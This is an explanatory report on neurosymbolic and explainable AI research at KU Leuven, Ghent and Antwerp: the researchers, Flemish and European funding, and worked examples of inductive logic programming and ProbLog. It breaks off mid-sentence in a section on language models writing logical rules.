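# Explainable and neurosymbolic AI research at KU Leuven, Ghent and Antwerp

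## The three universities and the question their work raises

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit logical rules, which people can write and read. Researchers at KU Leuven, Ghent University and the University of Antwerp, in the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, build such systems. They also develop ways to explain or formally check models that contain no logic. Much of the interest in neurosymbolic AI comes from the idea that a model with rules should be easier to understand, and easier to prove things about, than a neural network alone. This is not certain, because a neurosymbolic model still contains a neural network, and understanding a model is different from proving something about it.

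People use the word "neurosymbolic" loosely. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count an approach as neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures with a well-defined meaning take a direct part in learning or inference. In the abstract of the 2026 keynote *Neurosymbolic AI*, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven equates the field with logic plus probability plus neural networks. In the basic design, a neural network either supplies inputs to a set of logical rules or has to conform to those rules.

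### Who works where

Most of the neurosymbolic work comes from the Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence (DTAI) section of KU Leuven's computer science department. In a declarative language, a programmer states what is true and the computer works out what follows. The section's page on researchportal.be lists 152 current researchers.

De Raedt is a full professor there, directs Leuven.AI, the university's AI institute, and holds a guest professorship at Örebro University in Sweden. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), he says the research began when he wanted to do machine learning while working in a logic group. Probability came later and led to ProbLog, a language for logic programs whose facts are true with a stated probability. Neural networks followed when a visitor arrived who was already combining them with logic. Giuseppe Marra, an assistant professor in the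 section, also works on combining neural networks with logic.

Other DTAI professors work with different models. Jesse Davis and Hendrik Blockeel study tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. DTAI's *Verification for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* introduces Veritas, a tool that Davis, Laurens Devos and Wannes Meert developed for proving properties of such ensembles. Tias Guns and Bart Bogaerts work on constraint solving, the search for a timetable, route or product configuration that meets every stated requirement, and on explaining the solver's conclusions. According to KU Leuven's vacancy notice *Multiple PhD Positions in AI and Machine Learning*, the machine learning group within DTAI has six faculty members, more than ten postdocs and 35 doctoral students. Joost Vennekens, who applied logical reasoning engines to manufacturing, has moved from Leuven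 to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he has been a professor since February 2025, according to VUB AI Lab's *Joost Vennekens*.

In Ghent, the connection is largely through Thomas Demeester, an associate professor at IDLab, a laboratory of Ghent University and imec, the Flemish research centre for chips and digital technology. Demeester co-authored DeepProbLog, which connects ProbLog to neural networks. In *Short bio & research interests*, Demeester mentions neurosymbolic work on clinical reasoning and on patient data that mix tables with text, but says drug design will now take most of the available time. Demeester and Chris Develder lead the Text-to-Knowledge group, which works on language processing. Tench, a doctoral student in the group, is developing neurosymbolic ways to extract information from clinical data. In *About Me*, Tench reports having previously spent six years as a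 developer on Cyc, a decades-old attempt to write common sense down as logic.

Antwerp's researchers more often start from an already trained model. David Martens, professor of data science, directs the Applied Data Mining group and the Antwerp Center on Responsible AI (ACRAI), and chairs the Department of Engineering Management (Antwerp Management School, *David Martens*). ACRAI's *Meet the team* credits Martens and Foster Provost with pioneering counterfactual explanations in AI. A counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had 100 euros more income a month. Sofie Goethals is a professor in the same group. Walter Daelemans, full professor of computational linguistics, directs research at the language centre CLiPS. The University of Antwerp lists understanding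 and explaining the output of large language models as Daelemans's topic. José Oramas, at the Antwerp branch of IDLab, works on explaining models, with a focus on visual data.

### What the systems consist of

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It consists of small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a simple curve and hands the result to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and a stock of examples with known answers. For each example the computer measures the error, or loss, and then calculates the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

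new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A toy network has a single weight of 0.4. Its input is 1 for a photograph of a red traffic light, and the standard S-shaped curve converts the weighted input into a probability of 0.60 that the light is red. The right answer is 1. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the gradient is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. A step of size 1 therefore raises the weight to 0.80 and the probability to 0.69. Real networks are trained the same way with millions or billions of weights, and nothing in the training gives any single weight a meaning that a person could name.

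A logic program is readable by comparison. It consists of facts and if-then rules, and three lines are enough for a small one:

```
faces(light1, car7).
red(light1).
must_stop(C) :- faces(L, C), red(L).
```

The first two lines are facts: traffic light 1 faces car 7, and traffic light 1 is red. The third is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for any object. So any car C must stop if some light L faces it and L is red. When a user enters the query `must_stop(car7)`, the computer works backwards. It matches the query to the left side of the rule by setting C to car 7, then has to establish the two conditions. The first fact satisfies one, with light 1 as L, and the second fact satisfies the other. The chain from query to facts is a proof that anyone who can read the rule can check.

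Small decision trees are readable too. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on an input. A bank's tree for loans might first test whether an applicant's monthly income is at least 2,000 euros. Applicants who earn less are refused, and for the rest the decision depends on whether their existing debts exceed 10,000 euros. Ensembles, which combine many trees, usually predict better than a single tree but are harder to read. In an ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, one decision is the sum of 500 outputs, which together depend on up to 3,000 tests.

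Logic and trees can also require a lot of computing time, because many of the problems they involve are NP-hard or #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. Building a timetable under arbitrary requirements is NP-hard, and so are many questions about whether a tree ensemble can ever behave in an unwanted way. The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations. Thirty yes-or-no facts can be combined in more than a billion ways, and each further fact doubles that number. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, whereas a search can stop at the first solution. Calculating the probability of a query in a probabilistic logic program is #P-hard in general,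 because the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of facts in which the query is true.

A problem described by either term may still be solvable in practice. Solvers often exploit the structure of a large case and finish it in seconds, but they cannot guarantee the same for the next case. A designer therefore has to restrict the rules, settle for an approximation or accept that some runs will never finish. De Raedt conceded to Demers that the full combination of logic, probability and neural networks takes a lot of computation for this reason, and recommended building more specialised systems for specific tasks.

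### Interpretable, explained or verified

If the bank's loan officer, an unsuccessful applicant and a regulator all want to know whether they can trust its model, they are probably asking for different things.

The loan officer can learn how the model works if it is interpretable by design, meaning that the computation that produces the decision is itself short and uses terms the officer already knows. The two-test tree is interpretable in this sense because the officer can run it by hand, predict its answer for the next applicant, and notice a test that shouldn't be there. Interpretability can be tested by giving someone the model and a new input, hiding the output, and seeing whether they can work it out. A model's size matters as much as its form, since nobody could keep a whole tree with 4,000 endpoints in mind, even though each path is easy to follow.

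The applicant has a narrower interest in why this application failed. If the model is an ensemble or a neural network, a separate procedure can compute an answer after training. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and counterfactuals are usually of this kind. The applicant can use it to contest the decision or do something about it. One can test it by changing the application as the explanation describes and running the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation was false, however sensible it sounded. If the result changes to an approval, the explanation holds for this applicant but may not hold for the next one.

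A regulator, by contrast, may not care how the model works so long as it never does certain things. The regulator might reasonably demand that a higher income, with everything else equal, never turn an approval into a refusal. Verification means proving that such a property holds for every input in a given set, or finding a counterexample. The property must first be stated exactly in a specification. An independent program must be able to check the proof, and the model must actually fail on the counterexample. Trying 10,000 applications without finding a violation is not enough, because an untested application could still violate the property. Verification doesn't cover properties that nobody specified.

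These achievements can occur separately, since a small tree that anyone can read may break the regulator's rule and a network that provably obeys it may be unreadable. Mättas and colleagues likewise treat understandability and reliability as separate themes in their survey. Bogaerts's group in Leuven divides its work in much the same way. ILLC's *PhD and Postdoc positions on explanations for combinatorial search & optimization* advertises a doctoral post there on explanations that people can understand and a postdoctoral post on guarantees that solvers are correct. Both projects use proof logging, in which a solver records its inferences so that another program can check them. Such a log can run to millions of lines and can establish beyond reasonable doubt that an answer is right without helping anyone understand it.

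### What a proof explains when a network supplies the facts

At IJCAI 2025, an AI conference in Montreal, Demers asked De Raedt whether neurosymbolic AI can deliver explainability in a way that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, cannot. De Raedt replied that symbolic methods are explainable by nature because a proof is in a sense the explanation. When a neural network is involved, he said, the proof can still be part of the explanation. It provides higher-level concepts for building an explanation, such as the most likely proof of a conclusion, but doesn't show what happens deep inside the network.

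De Raedt also said that a designer can impose constraints on the learning process and then know that the model will satisfy them, which already justifies some trust. De Raedt added that "it's not a full explanation."

The remark about proofs concerns interpretability, while the remark about constraints is closer to verification, so evidence for one does little to support the other. Both are more careful than De Raedt's claim in *Unifying probability, logic and neural networks in neurosymbolic AI systems*, published by the Swedish research programme WASP, that AI systems without the ability to reason cannot justify and explain their results. That seems too strong, because a counterfactual for a plain neural network is a limited explanation that can be true even if the network does not reason.

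The traffic program shows how a sceptic could still object to the careful version. Suppose a neural network estimates the probability of `red(light1)` from a camera image, replacing the fact in the program. The light is red, but low sun has washed out the image and the network outputs 0.02. The model concludes with probability 0.02 that the car must stop, and the car drives on. The proof is correct, and the model has not broken the rule, since it never classed the light as red. The error occurred entirely in the network, which the proof does not cover.

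On this view, logic makes only the last step of the reasoning visible, and that is often the easy step, which a programmer could have written quickly. The hard step, getting from pixels to "red", stays hidden. The label "red" may also mislead, because a programmer chose it, and training on final answers alone does not necessarily tie it to red lights. Similarly, if the designer enforces a constraint only by adding a penalty for violations to the loss, training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out on new inputs. The guarantee De Raedt described needs a design in which the model cannot produce a forbidden output.

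De Raedt's standard for a good combination of neural networks and logic is that each should remain available in pure form as a special case. The neurosymbolic label therefore does not guarantee that a model is explainable. For example, if a model's only rule passes on the network's answer unchanged, its proofs are worthless as explanations.

An engineer can still trace the failure at the traffic light, which weakens the sceptic's argument. The engineer can open the image, see a red light, find the value 0.02 beside it, and conclude that the fault lies in perception and not in the rule. A single network that goes from pixels to "drive on" has no such intermediate value to inspect, unless someone adds one. How useful this is depends on whether a person can check the concept independently, which is easy for the colour of a light but may be close to impossible for a clinical judgement on which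 doctors disagree. David Debot, a doctoral candidate in Leuven, is among those working on this problem, and has a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML on a concept predictor that, according to Debot's CV, is the first to let a human user verify whether the learned concepts are aligned.

Counterfactuals and verification also work on purely neural models, which contain no logical rules. A neurosymbolic design therefore has to improve on a neural network combined with those tools. It has to give explanations that more often prove accurate when checked against the model, or guarantees that cover more, in an acceptable amount of computing time.

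## Who funds the research and which European networks it belongs to

Researchers at all three universities receive funding from the Flemish AI research programme (*Onderzoeksprogramma Artificiële Intelligentie Vlaanderen*), which the regional government launched in 2019. They also compete for ordinary Flemish research grants and for European ones. Many of these funders want AI to be "trustworthy", which can mean backed by a proof, an explanation or a legal check, so a grant for trustworthy AI may fund work that doesn't make any model easier to understand or verify.

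### The Flemish AI research programme

In May 2019 the Flemish government decided to spend 32 million euros a year on AI, on top of the grants researchers could already win from the Research Foundation Flanders (FWO), according to Departement EWI, its department for economy, science and innovation at the time. The department's *The three parts more in detail* divides this into 12 million for research, 15 million for the use of AI in companies, and about 5 million for training, public awareness, ethics and law.

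The research began in mid-2019 with four challenges: making complex decisions by combining learning with reasoning, running AI on small local devices, getting several AI systems to cooperate, and making AI that works smoothly with people. For the last challenge, Walter Daelemans of Antwerp led a work package on conversational agents, with Véronique Hoste and Chris Develder of Ghent among the co-leaders. Flanders AI Research Program (2022) reports 150 doctoral students, 100 more-senior researchers and 90 professors in 40 research groups as of January 2022.

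None of the four challenges was about trust or explanation. Responsible AI became a theme only in the programme's second cycle, from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2028. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)* reports that the consortium has more than 300 researchers from eleven partners: the five Flemish universities and the research centres imec, Flanders Make, VIB, VITO, Sirris and ILVO. Besides responsible AI, they work on human-centred AI, energy-efficient AI, AI that needs little data, and AI that withstands changes in its environment.

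*Speurgids 2025* (2026), a budget guide from Departement WEWIS, the successor to Departement EWI, has the latest official figures. The programme had 14.10 million euros in 2024 and 13.98 million in the initial budget for 2025. The department classes 9.69 million of the 2025 amount as research and development and the rest as scientific and technological services. Divided among 300 researchers, the 2025 total is less than 47,000 euros each, so the programme is probably one of several sources of money for many of them.

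It is unclear how much of this goes to trustworthy or explainable AI, because the budget has a single line for the whole programme and the Brussels description gives no amounts per theme. There is no reason to assume that the partners divide the money equally, but an equal split would leave about 2.8 million euros a year for responsible AI.

Even a precise figure for that theme could mislead. The theme of data-efficient AI includes systems that combine data with domain knowledge and expert experience, which nearly describes neurosymbolic AI. A Leuven project that adds rules to a neural network might belong there because the rules reduce the number of training examples it needs. Whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning would be secondary. A study of how people understand explanations could instead come under human-centred AI.

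The government commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate the first cycle. Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023), in *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, found that the research was of high quality and often internationally leading. Their expert panel thought the partners had achieved more together, under imec's coordination, than they would have with separate grants. The programme received about 55 million euros from 2019 to 2023, 73% of which went on staff. Researchers also raised substantial outside funding, including seven European Research Council grants, but relatively little came from companies.

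The evaluators were less happy with the international side and found little cooperation with other AI programmes and few papers with foreign co-authors. Some of the software "toolboxes" were very influential, while others were hardly more than collections of code. The programme had started with a target for only one indicator, the number of different organisations taking part in publicly funded projects. Departement EWI wanted to raise it from 200 to 300 in four years, and the programme comfortably exceeded that. This indicator measures reach and doesn't show whether anyone could understand or verify the resulting models.

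### Other Flemish money

FWO spends more on AI than the dedicated programme does. OECD's *Research Foundation Flanders* (2025) puts FWO's support for fundamental and basic AI research at about 22 million euros in 2024. Academics propose these projects themselves, so the government does not set the themes.

The 2025 budget also added 9.2 million euros for computing time and 2.4 million for services under the AI Factory Antenna, a scheme that gives Flemish researchers and companies access to European AI computing centres. The 9.2 million is nearly as much as the budget for the part of the AI research programme that counts as research and development. Matthias Diependaele, the minister responsible, writes in *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap, Innovatie en Industrie*, his explanation of the 2026 budget, that he plans to provide time on machines in Finland and Germany.

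These amounts come from different years and cover different kinds of spending, so they are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude:

| Purpose | Amount in euros | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish AI research programme | 13.98 million | 2025 | Departement WEWIS |
| AI projects proposed by academics, through FWO | about 22 million | 2024 | OECD |
| AI Factory Antenna, computing time and services | 11.6 million | 2025 | Departement WEWIS |
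| Budget line for the use of AI in companies | 7.5 million | 2025 | Departement WEWIS |
| Knowledge Centre Data & Society, on law and ethics | 0.76 million | 2025 | Departement WEWIS |

Universities also distribute money internally through their Special Research Funds (BOF, in the Dutch abbreviation). The government is cutting 14.5 million euros from these funds in 2026. Of this, 12.5 million comes from iBOF, which supports joint projects between universities, and 2 million from Methusalem, which gives leading researchers long-term support. BOF pays for a postdoctoral project in the Leuven group on Bayesian neurosymbolic AI for trustworthy machine learning, listed on Luc De Raedt's researchportal.be page as starting in January 2026. The cuts may not affect this project, since they fall only on iBOF and Methusalem.

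### European grants

The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual researchers to pursue their own ideas and selects them on scientific quality. Its Advanced Grants, for established researchers, normally pay up to 2.5 million euros over five years. De Raedt has won two of these grants. SYNTH, from the 2015 call, was about automating data science. DeepLog, short for Deep Probabilistic Logics, is from the 2023 call (agreement 101142702) and began on 1 November 2024.

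In a job advertisement, KU Leuven describes DeepLog's purpose as developing the foundations of neurosymbolic AI, so that a system can use both data and knowledge and can both learn and reason. The advertisement contains nothing about trust or explanation. DeepLog could therefore achieve its stated purpose, with a general theory and software that others adopt, without anyone testing whether people understand the resulting models better.

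Explanation is more central to CHAT-Opt, the ERC Consolidator Grant held by Tias Guns, who works on constraint solving at Leuven. Consolidator Grants normally pay mid-career researchers up to 2 million euros over five years. Guns uses his to develop solvers that users can question and correct, for example when a proposed timetable is formally valid but unworkable for the people in it.

The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions fund training and moves between countries. LeMuR (Learning with Multiple Representations) is one of the scheme's doctoral networks, in which institutions in several countries train doctoral students together. NeSySCALE is a postdoctoral fellowship from the 2025 call. The fellow will join the DTAI group in Leuven under Giuseppe Marra and De Raedt and try to make neurosymbolic reasoning fast enough for practical use.

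*Beyond the black box*, CORDIS's description of the project, gives the example of a hospital that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network turns raw medical data into observations with probabilities, and a logic program infers the patient's risk from these. According to CORDIS, this makes the predictions transparent and explainable.

As with the traffic light, that is true of the rules but not of the network that supplies the observations. The project also promises formal guarantees on approximation errors, but these cover only the error introduced by the faster method, not errors in the network's observations. Suppose the exact calculation would give a sepsis risk of 0.30 and the guarantee limits the error to 0.01. The faster method must then return a value between 0.29 and 0.31, even if the network has misread the patient's data and the true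 risk is 0.80.

### European networks and the Swedish connection

TAILOR was the European network closest to the Leuven group's interests. Linköping University in Sweden coordinated the EU-funded network, which aimed to develop trustworthy AI by integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning. KU Leuven was a partner. TAILOR started in 2020 and has since ended. Members met at joint workshops and summer schools, and the network had a fund for visits between laboratories.

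CLAIRE and ELLIS both date from 2018, and neither depends on a single project grant. CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, is a confederation of laboratories from all branches of AI, including the symbolic ones, and it lobbies for European research funding. ELLIS grew out of machine learning. It selects research sites as "units", including one in Leuven, and runs a doctoral programme in which students have supervisors in two countries. Membership brings contacts, students and some political weight, but it is not evidence that a member's models are trustworthy, because neither organisation certifies models.

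The link with Sweden is a personal one. Alongside the position at Örebro University, De Raedt holds a Wallenberg guest professorship in WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, which gets most of its money from the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. De Raedt was also on the programme committee of an invitation-only forum on the foundations of neurosymbolic AI, which WASP (2025) announced for 17 to 20 March 2026 at Rånäs Castle. Its topics included mathematical guarantees, reasoning, safety, and links with databases and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. An earlier workshop on the same foundations took place in Chile in 2024. WASP gives Leuven a second source of support and a place to work on the theory of guarantees.

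### What the funders mean by trustworthy

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. This definition is broad enough that two projects can each satisfy part of it and have almost nothing in common.

Some funders are mainly concerned with reliability. The Flemish programme's resilient AI theme covers systems that keep performing well when their environment changes, such as a factory camera that still works after someone replaces the lighting. Engineers can test a purely neural model for this, but a good result would not help them understand how the model works.

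The main case for NeSySCALE in its CORDIS description is that people cannot see why a deep neural network made a prediction, which limits the use of such networks in healthcare and other regulated fields. The description goes straight from this to calling the result reliable and trustworthy. WASP likewise expects neurosymbolic AI to produce "explainable, trustworthy, and safe systems". Neither description includes a test of whether a system has become explainable, such as asking doctors to predict its output for a new patient. Both are short texts for the general public, so a full evaluation plan would be too much to expect, but they are not evidence that the designs work.

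Flanders has a separate budget for legal compliance. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society advises on privacy and writes guidelines that should help companies avoid, for instance, systems that systematically disadvantage one group of people. Diependaele plans to renew the government's agreement with the centre in 2026 to build up more legal and ethical expertise. Companies can follow such guidelines with any kind of model, so this funding does not favour neurosymbolic designs.

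These funders mostly mention harms from ordinary use, such as unfair treatment or a prediction that a hospital cannot explain. The descriptions by CORDIS, WASP and the Flemish programme do not mention catastrophic risk, for example from AI systems that escape human control. Some public funders do consider it, including the British research agency ARIA in its Safeguarded AI programme.

De Raedt's latest projects give a rough idea of how the Leuven research is funded. Of the ten most recent of his 98 projects listed on researchportal.be, BOF funds two, and the ERC, FWO and the Flemish AI programme fund one each. None of these funders has preventing AI catastrophes as its purpose. The university's "own budget" covers the other five projects, and can include gifts from donors whom researchportal.be does not name. Research that such donors might want to support can also get ordinary funding. BOF,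 for example, has funded a project on safe neurosymbolic reinforcement learning since October 2024.

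## Learning rules from data and giving them probabilities

An expert can write the rules of a neurosymbolic model by hand, as in the traffic program, or a computer can learn them from examples. Researchers in Leuven have worked on learning rules since the early 1990s, in a field called inductive logic programming (ILP). An ILP system takes background facts and a set of positive and negative examples, and searches for a logic program that implies the positive examples but not the negative ones.

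Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) defined the task precisely in *Inductive Logic Programming*. The background facts must not contradict the negative examples, and they must not already imply all the positive ones, because then there would be nothing to learn. Together with the learned rules, they must imply every positive example without contradicting any negative one. Rules that meet these conditions may still be false, because they go beyond the evidence.

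### A search in two steps

A small family, adapted from Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, is enough to show the search. The background consists of four facts:

```
parent(ann, amy).       parent(amy, amelia).
parent(linda, gavin).   parent(gavin, amelia).
```

The positive examples are that Ann and Linda are grandparents of Amelia. The negative examples are that Amy is a grandparent of Amelia and that Amelia is a grandparent of Ann. The system has to define the predicate `grandparent`. A predicate is the name of a property or relation.

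Many systems search from general to specific. They start with a rule that has no conditions, such as one that makes everyone a grandparent of everyone, and then add one condition at a time. A rule "covers" an example if the rule implies that example. By default, Aleph, one of the most popular ILP systems, scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative examples it covers.

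| Step | Conditions for `grandparent(A, B)` | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First refinement, rejected | `parent(A, B)` | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| First refinement, kept | `parent(A, C)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second refinement | `parent(A, C), parent(C, B)` | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The system can discard `parent(A, B)` and every longer rule that contains it, because adding conditions never makes a rule cover more examples. The condition `parent(A, C)` requires A to have some child C, which rules out Amelia as a grandparent but not Amy. The second refinement also rules out Amy, whose only child in the data is Amelia. If a rule covers only some of the positive examples, the system usually keeps it and searches for another rule to cover the rest.

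Four examples aren't enough to settle the matter, however. This rule also scores 2:

```
grandparent(A, B) :- parent(A, C), parent(C, amelia).
```

The rule makes Ann a grandparent of everyone, including Linda, because Ann's child is a parent of Amelia. Anyone who knows what a grandparent is can see the mistake by reading the rule. If a neural network had learned the same thing, someone would have to test the network on the right pair of people to notice.

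### The Leuven systems

Muggleton and De Raedt also described a more cautious task, in which the system searches for all rules that hold throughout a database. Suppose the database records that Tweety and Oliver are birds and that Tweety flies. The rule "birds fly" is acceptable in the first task because it explains why Tweety flies and no negative example mentions Oliver. It is unacceptable in the second task because anything missing from the database counts as false, and the database doesn't list Oliver as flying. Claudien, which De Raedt and Luc Dehaspe published in 1997, searches for rules of the second kind.

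TILDE, published by Hendrik Blockeel and De Raedt in 1998, learns decision trees. Ordinary tree learners need the same table columns for every example, which is awkward when one machine has two worn parts and another has none. A test in TILDE can contain a variable, such as "is there a worn part X?"

Cropper and Dumančić work through an example with four machines. The background facts are that gears and chains are replaceable but engines and wheels are not. The first machine has a worn gear and a worn chain and should be fixed. The second has a worn engine and a worn chain, and the third has a worn wheel. Both should go back to the manufacturer. The fourth has no worn parts and is fine.

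TILDE chooses the test that most reduces uncertainty about the right action. At the start this uncertainty is 1.5 bits. Asking whether any part is worn separates the fourth machine from the others and lowers the average to 0.69 bits. Asking only whether some part is irreplaceable achieves nothing at this stage, because the background facts give the same answer for every machine. Among the three machines with worn parts, though, asking whether a worn part is irreplaceable separates the actions perfectly. The resulting program is:

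```
class(sendback) :- worn(X), irreplaceable(X), !.
class(fix) :- worn(X), !.
class(ok).
```

The exclamation mark makes the computer stop once that rule has applied, so the order of the rules matters. On its own, the second line would mean that an engineer should fix any machine with a worn part, which is wrong for two of the four. The reader has to take it as "otherwise, if a part is worn". That is easy with three rules, but in a program with a hundred, the last one applies only if none of the other ninety-nine does.

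TILDE can also miss a good rule because it evaluates only one condition at a time. Suppose engineers should fix a machine if a worn part has more than three components. Every part has some number of components, so the condition "X has Y components" doesn't help by itself, and TILDE would reject it before testing "Y is greater than 3". The user has to set TILDE to test the two conditions together.

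The Leuven group reused these trees for other tasks. In *Top-down induction of clustering trees*, Blockeel, De Raedt and Ramon (2000) adapted them to group examples without class labels. Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens used similar trees in relational reinforcement learning, where an agent learned to stack blocks and could apply what it had learned to a different number of blocks.

Blockeel (1999) announced his own doctoral thesis and Dehaspe's in *Two data mining PhD theses, K. U. Leuven, Belgium*. Dehaspe's thesis was about finding frequent patterns in relational data. Its system, WARMR, counts how many examples contain a pattern, such as a ring of atoms attached to a certain chemical group. It extends only the frequent patterns, since adding a condition can never make a pattern more common.

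### Rules about molecules

Chemistry was an obvious application, because a molecule consists of atoms and the bonds between them. Cropper and Dumančić describe work from 1992 in which Ross King and colleagues gave the ILP system Golem pairs of drugs, with the more active one marked, and facts about the chemical groups at three positions on each molecule. In one of the rules Golem learned, drug A is better than drug B if all of the following are true:

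- B has nothing attached at positions 4 and 5, and its group at position 3 has a flexibility above 6.
- A's group at position 3 is less flexible than B's, has a polarisability of 1 and has a hydrogen-donor value of 0.

A chemist can see from this that too much flexibility at position 3 may be harmful, and can make a new molecule to test the idea. The rule doesn't show why the threshold is 6, or whether flexibility causes the difference or is only correlated with it.

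King and colleagues later applied another ILP system, Progol, to 230 nitro compounds to predict which ones cause mutations. Earlier researchers had found that regression worked on 188 of them but not on the other 42. Progol's rules were about as accurate as the best statistical and neural models on the 188, and a single learned rule was significantly more accurate than regression or a neural network on the 42. Using readable rules therefore did not reduce accuracy here, although the dataset was small and already in symbolic form, which suits ILP.

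### Adding probabilities with ProbLog

The systems described so far treat each fact as true or false. Statistical relational learning adds probability to relational data and rules. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) describes most of the field's methods as using logic as a template for building a network of random variables. ProbLog, which De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead attaches probabilities directly to facts and leaves the rules as they are. Its semantics, which defines what a program's probabilities are, goes back to work by Taisuke Sato in 1995.

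The standard example is an alarm that goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The first line means that a burglary happens with probability 0.1. ProbLog treats the facts with probabilities as independent of one another. A possible world is one complete choice of which of them are true, and its probability is a product:

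P(world) = product of p over the true facts × product of (1 − p) over the false facts

The rules then determine what else is true in that world. The probability of a query is the sum over the worlds in which the query is true:

P(query) = sum of P(world) over all worlds where the facts and rules imply the query

Two uncertain facts give four worlds:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of the world | Alarm |
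|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | true |
| true | false | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | true |
| false | true | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | true |
| false | false | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | false |

The alarm therefore goes off with probability 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.28. Adding the probabilities of the two proofs, 0.1 for the burglary and 0.2 for the earthquake, gives 0.30, which is too high because it counts the world with both events twice. The error carries over to anything that depends on the alarm. De Raedt and Kimmig add a neighbour, Mary, who hears the alarm with probability 0.7 and then calls. The correct probability that she calls is 0.196, but adding the proofs gives 0.21.

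ProbLog can also reason backwards from evidence, using the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(query given evidence) = P(query and evidence) / P(evidence)

If the alarm has gone off, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36. But the most likely proof of the alarm is the earthquake. De Raedt mentioned the most likely proof as a possible building block for explanations. An explanation of a probabilistic conclusion may need several proofs, though, because a homeowner who saw only the most likely one wouldn't learn that there is still about a 36% chance of a burglary.

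The independence assumption is also easy to miss, because no line of the program states it. The true probability of an alarm would be 0.20 if burglaries only happened during earthquakes, and 0.30 if the two never coincided. A programmer who knows of such a connection can express it with extra rules or with a choice between alternatives. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), for example, uses three alternatives for earthquakes (none, mild and severe, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), exactly one of which is true in each world.

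Listing every world is impractical for large programs, so ProbLog compiles the query into a circuit, a more compact form of the same calculation. The probabilities may come from an expert or from data. In DeepProbLog, they may also come from a neural network, through a construct called a neural predicate. Learning the rules and their probabilities together is harder, and Cropper and Dumančić found only a few systems that do this, including ProbFOIL, by De Raedt and colleagues.

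### What a reader can inspect in learned rules

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, treats a set of learned rules, possibly with a proof attached, as an explanation of the examples. Such an explanation may not help people. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding test: people who see the learned rules should get better at the task themselves. According to Cropper and Dumančić, Muggleton and colleagues demonstrated such an improvement in 2018, but it is still unclear when to expect one.

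One obstacle is the size of the rule set. Systems that learn one rule at a time don't guarantee the shortest program. Some systems can shorten a program by inventing predicates, but this creates another obstacle. If the background has only `mother` and `father`, a definition of `grandparent` needs four rules, one for each combination. With an invented predicate, three shorter rules are enough:

```
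grandparent(X, Z) :- p1(X, Y), p1(Y, Z).
p1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

Here `p1` obviously means "parent". In a program about proteins, an invented predicate might match a concept biologists already have a name for, or it might match nothing, and the reader would have to work out which. Knorf, a system that reorganises learned programs, can cut their length by half or more, partly by inventing more predicates. If readability were measured by counting rules or conditions, the shorter program would score better even if no one understood the new predicates.

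Most systems can cope with a few mislabelled examples by accepting rules that don't fit perfectly, but most also assume that the background facts are correct. If the family data wrongly made Amy a child of Linda, the system would treat that as true, and every proof built on it would appear valid. This is a serious limitation for images or speech, which a person or program must first turn into facts.

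With at most five conditions per rule, 20 possible conditions give about 21,700 candidate rules, and 100 give about 79 million. A program combines several rules, so there are even more possible programs. Users therefore have to restrict the search, for instance by declaring which predicates may appear in a rule and how often. Cropper and Dumančić complain that this often takes trial and error by a specialist, and that a small mistake can make a good solution impossible to find. Someone who reads the final rules can check what they contain, but can't tell whether the restrictions excluded a better rule.

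### Rules written by language models

Language models can avoid much of this difficulty by writing rules from a description in ordinary language. De Raedt told Demers in 2025 that he had never expected to see computers write programs in his lifetime. He said language models now did it very well, "though not perfect yet".

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately language models write logical constraints. Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, received descriptions of 18 neurosymbolic tasks, along with the names and meanings of the variables. The study compared the combinations of values that each model's formula allowed with those that the correct formula allowed. Precision is the share of the combinations allowed by the model's formula that are valid, recall is the share of the valid combinations that it allows,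 and F1 combines the two into a score between 0 and 1.

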